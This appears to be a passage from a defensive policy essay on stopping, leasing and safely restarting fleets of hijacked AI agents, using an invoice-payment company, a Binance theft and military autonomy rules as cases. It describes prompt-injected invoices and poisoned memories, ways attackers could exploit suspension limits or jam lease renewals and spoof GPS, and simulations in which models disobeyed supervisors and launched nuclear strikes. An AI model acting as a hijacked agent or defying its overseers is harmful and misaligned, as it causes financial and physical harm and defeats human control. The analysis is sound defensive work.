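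Thirty-five seconds is fast for a central system that has to reach jobs running on many machines. For one hijacked invoice agent, that delay would cost about €29,000, much less than the €750,000 lost before anyone gave the halt order. For the whole fleet, it would cost €58 million. The 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, so they don't include the time OpenAI would take to notice a problem and decide to act. Stopping a model's output also doesn't cancel credentials that the job has already passed on.

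The first response to a hijacked fleet therefore has to be automatic. The invoice company normally makes about 70 payments a minute, and a fully hijacked fleet would attempt 20,000. The gateway could stop payments whenever the rate passed 300 a minute, and wait for a person. The limit would have to allow for busy days at the end of the month, and it wouldn't catch an attacker who stayed below it. But it would work within seconds, without any judgement about why the agents were making the payments.

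The company should also rehearse withdrawing authority. Once a month, it could cancel the authority of a randomly chosen agent, have that agent keep sending harmless test requests, and time how long each service continues to accept them. This would measure the last part of the formula. The rehearsal is also likely to reveal gaps in the procedure, such as a service that nobody knows how to disconnect, before a real hijacking.

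### False alarms

People deciding whether to halt an agent will usually have incomplete evidence. A week after the theft, the exchanges Binance and Deribit removed access keys linked to the trading service SignalPlus. Smith (2026) reports in *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning* that they did so after Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, warned of a possible security problem, while its cause and extent were still unconfirmed. Customers who traded through those keys lost access, which may have been unnecessary. But the exchanges could issue new keys later, and stolen coins would have been harder to recover.

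For a single invoice agent, suspending first and investigating afterwards is much the better choice on these figures. The detector described in the discussion of monitoring raised about 1,000 alarms a day, of which 0.94% were real. If the hijacked agents are of the fast kind, waiting five minutes for a decision costs €250,000 when the alarm is real, or an average of €2,350 across all alarms, real and false. Suspending an agent that has not been hijacked for an hour delays about two payments. Suspending an agent for an hour at every alarm would lose the company only 2% of the fleet's working time.

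The case for suspending the agent is weaker if the hijacked agent diverts only one payment. Suspension then saves an average of at most €47 per alarm, and holding that one payment would save just as much.

Stopping the whole fleet for an hour delays about 4,200 payments, which is still tolerable. The greater danger is that nobody knows how to restart the fleet safely. A halt could then last two weeks and delay 1.4 million payments, and some suppliers would stop delivering. An employee who expects that will hesitate to stop the fleet, so being able to restart quickly also shortens the time to decide.

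### Attackers who want a shutdown

Attackers can exploit automatic suspension to disrupt a company. Someone who can't get an agent to steal could email 2,000 invoices with crude hidden instructions. If every agent that reads one triggers an alarm, and every alarm suspends an agent, the emails stop the company's payments. The attacker could demand money to end the attack, or could set off 500 alarms to keep the reviewers busy while another agent diverts payments.

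It helps to separate what an agent has read from what it has done, a distinction the DriftNet detector made in tests. If an agent ignored the hidden text, the company should set aside the invoice, block the sender and leave the agent working. The company would suspend an agent only for its own actions, such as trying to pay an unregistered account, which an attacker can't cause without at least partly succeeding.

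If a rule limits automatic suspensions to, for example, 5% of a fleet of 2,000 agents, an attacker might set off 100 alarms so that the agents he really wants are safe from automatic suspension. Once the limit is reached, the gateway could restrict all the remaining agents to paying registered suppliers against a purchase order, and hold everything else for a person to review. Most invoices would still be paid. The attacker would have caused a nuisance, but he would find it harder to steal and so have less reason to try.

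Halt orders also need protection from forgery, but one authorised person's signature should be enough, because waiting for a second signature would slow the response.

### Restarting from a clean state

After a halt, the company has to bring the agents back without bringing the attacker back with them. Doing things in the wrong order can undo the work. If it issues new credentials to a machine that an intruder still controls, he gets the new ones too. A reasonable sequence is:

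1. Copy the agents' memories, contexts and logs before changing anything, so that investigators can look for the cause.
2. Work out when the hijacking began, and by what route.
3. Remove the cause. If it was a forged invoice that is still in the inbox, a freshly rebuilt agent will read it again and may be hijacked within minutes.
4. Rebuild the machines from approved files, and don't try to repair the old ones. Check the measurements by attestation.
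5. Restore each agent's memory, and the supplier register, from a copy made before the hijacking began.
6. Issue new keys and tokens, and make sure the old ones fail.
7. Compare every payment since the hijacking began with the purchase orders and the suppliers' own records.

The second step is the hardest. The attackers were inside one Binance engineer's computer from September, several weeks before they took any money, and they removed traces of the break-in. Restoring the company's systems from a week-old backup would have restored the attackers' access too. Poisoned memories can also go unused for many sessions, so the company should keep old copies for longer than seems necessary. For 2,000 agents with 10 megabytes of memory each, daily copies for 90 days would take up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

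Restoring an old copy also discards legitimate information the agents have learned since, such as a supplier's new billing address. If each memory entry records which document it came from, the company can keep the later entries and delete only those that trace back to the forged invoice or to an agent that read it. This is riskier because the recorded sources may be incomplete. For payment agents, it seems safer to restore the old copy and let them relearn the rest from the register. For a research assistant with a year of notes, deleting only the suspect entries might be reasonable.

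If the company can't find a date when it is sure the agents were clean, it should start them with empty memories. It also has to consider whether the model itself was the cause, because rebuilding every machine from the approved files would then reinstall the fault.

The company should restart its 2,000 agents in stages. It could begin with 20, limit them to small payments and have people check everything they do. Together, the 20 agents would make 1,000 payments a day. If some remaining fault misdirected one payment in 1,000, the checkers would have a 63% chance of seeing it on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. They could still miss a fault that occurs only under rare conditions, so the lower payment limits should stay in place for some time after the other agents restart.

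Binance also restarted in stages. It rebuilt the affected wallet systems and the internal AI tool, replaced the compromised devices and withdrew the credentials used in the attack. On 6 November it was still restoring withdrawals one group of currencies at a time, as Smith (2026) reports in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens*. The theft had lasted less than four hours, and the target date for those six tokens, 13 November, was 15 days after it.

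## What should an agent do when it cannot reach its operator?

An operator can switch off only the systems it can still reach. Suppose the invoice company runs 200 of its agents in a second data centre, with their own payment gateway and bank connection. If the link to headquarters fails, the agents can still pay suppliers, but nobody at headquarters can cancel their authority to do so.

The link may have failed by accident, or someone who has hijacked the agents may have cut it to block a recall. Inside the data centre the two look the same, because no messages arrive in either case. If the link fails by accident 12 times a year and an attacker cuts it once in ten years, only one outage in 121 is an attack. But the attacker would choose a time when the agents were already working for him. If they carried on until they heard otherwise, he could keep stealing for as long as he kept the link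 down. But if they stopped at the first missed message, every damaged cable would stop the payments.

The gateway doesn't have to work out the cause if the agents' authority runs out by itself.

### Leases

A lease is authority that lapses unless the operator renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way for computers to share files safely when one of them might crash or lose contact. For the second data centre, a lease could work like this:

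1. Headquarters signs a grant for the gateway: it may pay registered suppliers up to €5,000 each and €2.1 million in any hour, which is about the most these agents normally pay. The grant lasts 60 minutes.
2. Every ten minutes the gateway asks for a new grant and sends a fresh random number with the request.
3. Headquarters checks that nobody has withdrawn the authority, then signs a new grant that includes the random number. An attacker therefore can't pass off an old grant as a new one.
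4. Before each payment, the gateway checks the signature, the limits and the time left.
5. If the time runs out, the gateway holds all further payments until it receives a new grant.

Headquarters can withdraw the gateway's authority without getting a message through, because the gateway's lease ends unless headquarters keeps signing renewals. When the link fails, the lease has between 50 and 60 minutes left, so outages shorter than 50 minutes do no harm. An attacker who cuts the link can take at most €2.1 million before the lease ends. A four-hour lease would cover more outages, but with the same hourly limit it would raise that maximum to €8.4 million.

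The gateway has to enforce the lease, because a hijacked agent could ignore it. The gateway also needs a clock that an intruder can't change, since setting the clock back a day would extend the lease by a day. It is safer to count elapsed time on a protected hardware timer, starting when the gateway sends its request for a new lease. If an attacker then delays the reply by 40 minutes, a one-hour lease has only 20 minutes left when it arrives. The timer may reset when the machine restarts, so the gateway should treat every lease as expired after a restart. Ordinary drift matters very little, since a timer that loses 50 microseconds per second would extend a one-hour lease by 0.18 seconds.

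### What happens at expiry

The operator has to choose the agent's behaviour at expiry beforehand, since the agent won't be able to ask.

| Behaviour | Where it is right | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Paying invoices, most of which can wait until tomorrow | An attacker can halt the work by cutting the link |
| Finish the current step, then stop | Moving money between two of the company's accounts, where stopping halfway could leave it in neither | A hijacked agent can make the step last as long as it likes |
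| Return to a safe state | Flying a delivery drone, which can't stop in mid-air | The drone may be wrong about where it is |
| Carry on | Running a ventilator that keeps a patient alive | Nobody can correct a bad setting |

An agent that loses contact with its operator can safely finish its current step only if separate software limits that step, for instance to one transfer and 30 seconds. An agent that keeps working while out of contact doesn't need to keep all its powers. For example, an agent controlling a ventilator could continue adjusting the air supply within the range a doctor approved, but lose the power to change that range.

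Enemies jam radio links, which gives armed forces a further reason to let weapons carry on without contact. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) mentions Russia's V2U, a munition that reportedly works without a radio link. Jamming can't stop such a weapon, but its own side can't call it back either.

### Nuclear authority delegated in advance

A lease reduces what an agent may do while it can't reach its operator. American presidents did the opposite with nuclear weapons by giving commanders powers that took effect when they couldn't reach the president. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, trace this to May 1957, when President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances if there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide.

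Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had such authority. A plan called Project Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, under certain circumstances, if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders respond to only one of the two countries, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of the delegated powers in 1976, but it is not publicly known whether any remain.

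The main argument for delegation was that, without it, an enemy could disable the whole arsenal by killing the president or cutting communications. One alternative was to rely on the legal line of succession, but those officials might be dead, unreachable or unprepared to manage a nuclear war. Another was to pass command automatically down the military ranks, which could produce several acting presidents as communication links failed and recovered. With delegation, the president could set the conditions as tightly as he liked and take back control once contact returned. Delegation also cost almost nothing, whereas a communications network able to survive every kind of attack would have been unaffordable.

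However, delegation conflicts with coded locks. A commander who may have to act alone must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so he can also make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers conclude that delegation favours "always" over "never" in the always/never dilemma and depends on the commanders' integrity. They also doubt that control would return smoothly to civilians in a fast-moving crisis.

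For AI agents, the greater problem is that an attacker can cut off contact deliberately. If losing contact with headquarters gave the second data centre permission to approve new suppliers, a thief could obtain that permission just by cutting the link. The company could still let the gateway refuse more when contact is lost, for example by suspending an agent without asking. Feaver and Geers similarly find a stronger case for delegating authority to use defensive weapons, such as nuclear air defence missiles, which are useful only for a few minutes and less likely to escalate a war. Delegating even those carried a risk, because they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada.

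### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that act without an operator. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It prohibited those on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that sentence. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because senior officials must generally approve any weapon with a mode in which it picks its own targets, both before development and before use. There are exceptions, such as defending a base against incoming missiles.

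The 2023 version has a broader rule. A weapon must complete an attack within a period and an area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The rule resembles a lease, because a weapon without a link to its operator may continue while it remains inside those limits. Otherwise it would have to end the attack, since it can't get further input.

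The directive also requires designers to protect weapons against tampering and hacking by unauthorised parties, in proportion to the harm that interference could do. Testers must try the weapon against enemies who adapt, and the armed service that owns it must watch for changes that call for new tests. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the list of possible causes of failure still includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (sending false signals). The Pentagon doesn't aim for the lowest possible risk, because a weapon could reach that level by never attacking.

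People often describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this requirement a myth. The text supports Horowitz, because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't apply to most software agents.

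### The June 2026 memorandum

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. One aim was to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". On 24 July Tan described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December.

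The memorandum does not specify what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which nobody can do without a link. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Short leases conflict with this instruction, because an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming the renewals. A lease that lasted for one mission and covered one area would reduce the conflict, but it would also lengthen the time during which nobody could recall the weapon.

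Congress may add its own rules. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk of foreign manipulation intended to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's bill that would require ways to supervise an autonomous weapon, end its attack and take manual control. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate text may not become law. Even with all of these controls, a remotely operated weapon could be out of reach when an enemy jams the link.

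### False navigation signals

An attacker may be able to misdirect a vehicle with false navigation signals, without breaking into it or forging its orders. Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this in June 2012 at White Sands, a missile range in New Mexico. While a small helicopter drone hovered on autopilot, they transmitted false satellite navigation signals from a hilltop several hundred metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground.

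The drone was the right one, running its original software and trying to carry out a genuine order to hover. It would have passed checks on its identity, software and orders, because the attack changed only its information about where it was. Iran claimed to have captured a US surveillance drone in 2011 with false navigation signals, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

Ordinary civilian satellite navigation receivers accept any signal in the right format. Military signals are encrypted, but an attacker can record real ones and retransmit them with a delay. A camera or motion sensor can reveal a conflict with the satellite position if the autopilot gives the sensor's data enough weight.

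An attacker could combine jamming with false navigation signals. If a delivery drone flies home when its lease expires, a thief could jam the renewals, wait for the lease to lapse, and then send false satellite signals that guide the drone to his own yard. Landing at once might be safer over an empty field, but not over a motorway. False satellite signals can also carry the wrong time, so a drone that sets its clock by them might keep flying after its lease has expired.

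### Tool or subordinate

An agent relies more on its own judgement the longer it is out of contact. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that armed forces should treat agents as subordinates and teach them their commander's intent, so that they can continue when cut off. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, thinks the word "respect" in the memorandum implies a choice to follow or break a rule, which no tool has. He also wants units to run their own models, because an enemy can cut the connection to a vendor's data centre. His experience comes from running dozens of agents at home, as a hobby, to look for underpriced computer hardware. He would begin with intelligence and cyber work and keep agents away from physical force for now.

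Nichols doesn't want agents that refuse orders. He removes refusals from his own models and suggests that the military do the same, train the models on the law of war, and then retest them. The commander would remain responsible for everything the models did.

The strongest argument for a right to refuse comes from human subordinates. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, and the memorandum defines a chain of command as serving "a lawful objective". Refusal can matter most when nobody can ask for confirmation. In October 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 was out of contact with Moscow while US ships dropped practice depth charges around it. By some later accounts, the captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If a thief stole an operator's signing keys, the thief's orders would pass every check, and the agent's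 refusal to follow a strange order might be the only remaining safeguard.

Those who regard agents as tools answer that only people can be responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Nichols concedes part of this, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. An agent that refuses may also be following someone else's policy. Liang describes how the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

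An agent's judgement may be bad, too. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes simulations in which researchers gave 12 models the role of national decision-makers, and some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are old by late 2026, and models might behave differently in a real war. Still, Shanahan (2025), a retired general, expects in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be far harder than directing them to particular tasks. He thinks any use near nuclear command must begin with clear limits set by people.

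These simulations are better evidence against letting agents act on their own initiative than against letting them refuse orders. The disobedient models launched something, whereas an agent with only a right to refuse could only decline an order and wait. An attacker could trick it into declining a good order, but if the agent then stopped, the attacker would gain little that he couldn't get by cutting its link to the operator. That risk is tolerable for an agent that processes invoices, but much less so for a missile defence system, where one wrong refusal could lead to many deaths.

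The invoice company could therefore let its agents object to an order without letting them choose what to do instead. Suppose the link to the second data centre comes back, and the first signed order from headquarters raises the payment limit to €50,000 and adds a new supplier. An agent that found this suspicious could ask the gateway to hold the order until a second person had signed it. If the order was genuine, the hold would slightly delay the supplier's payment.
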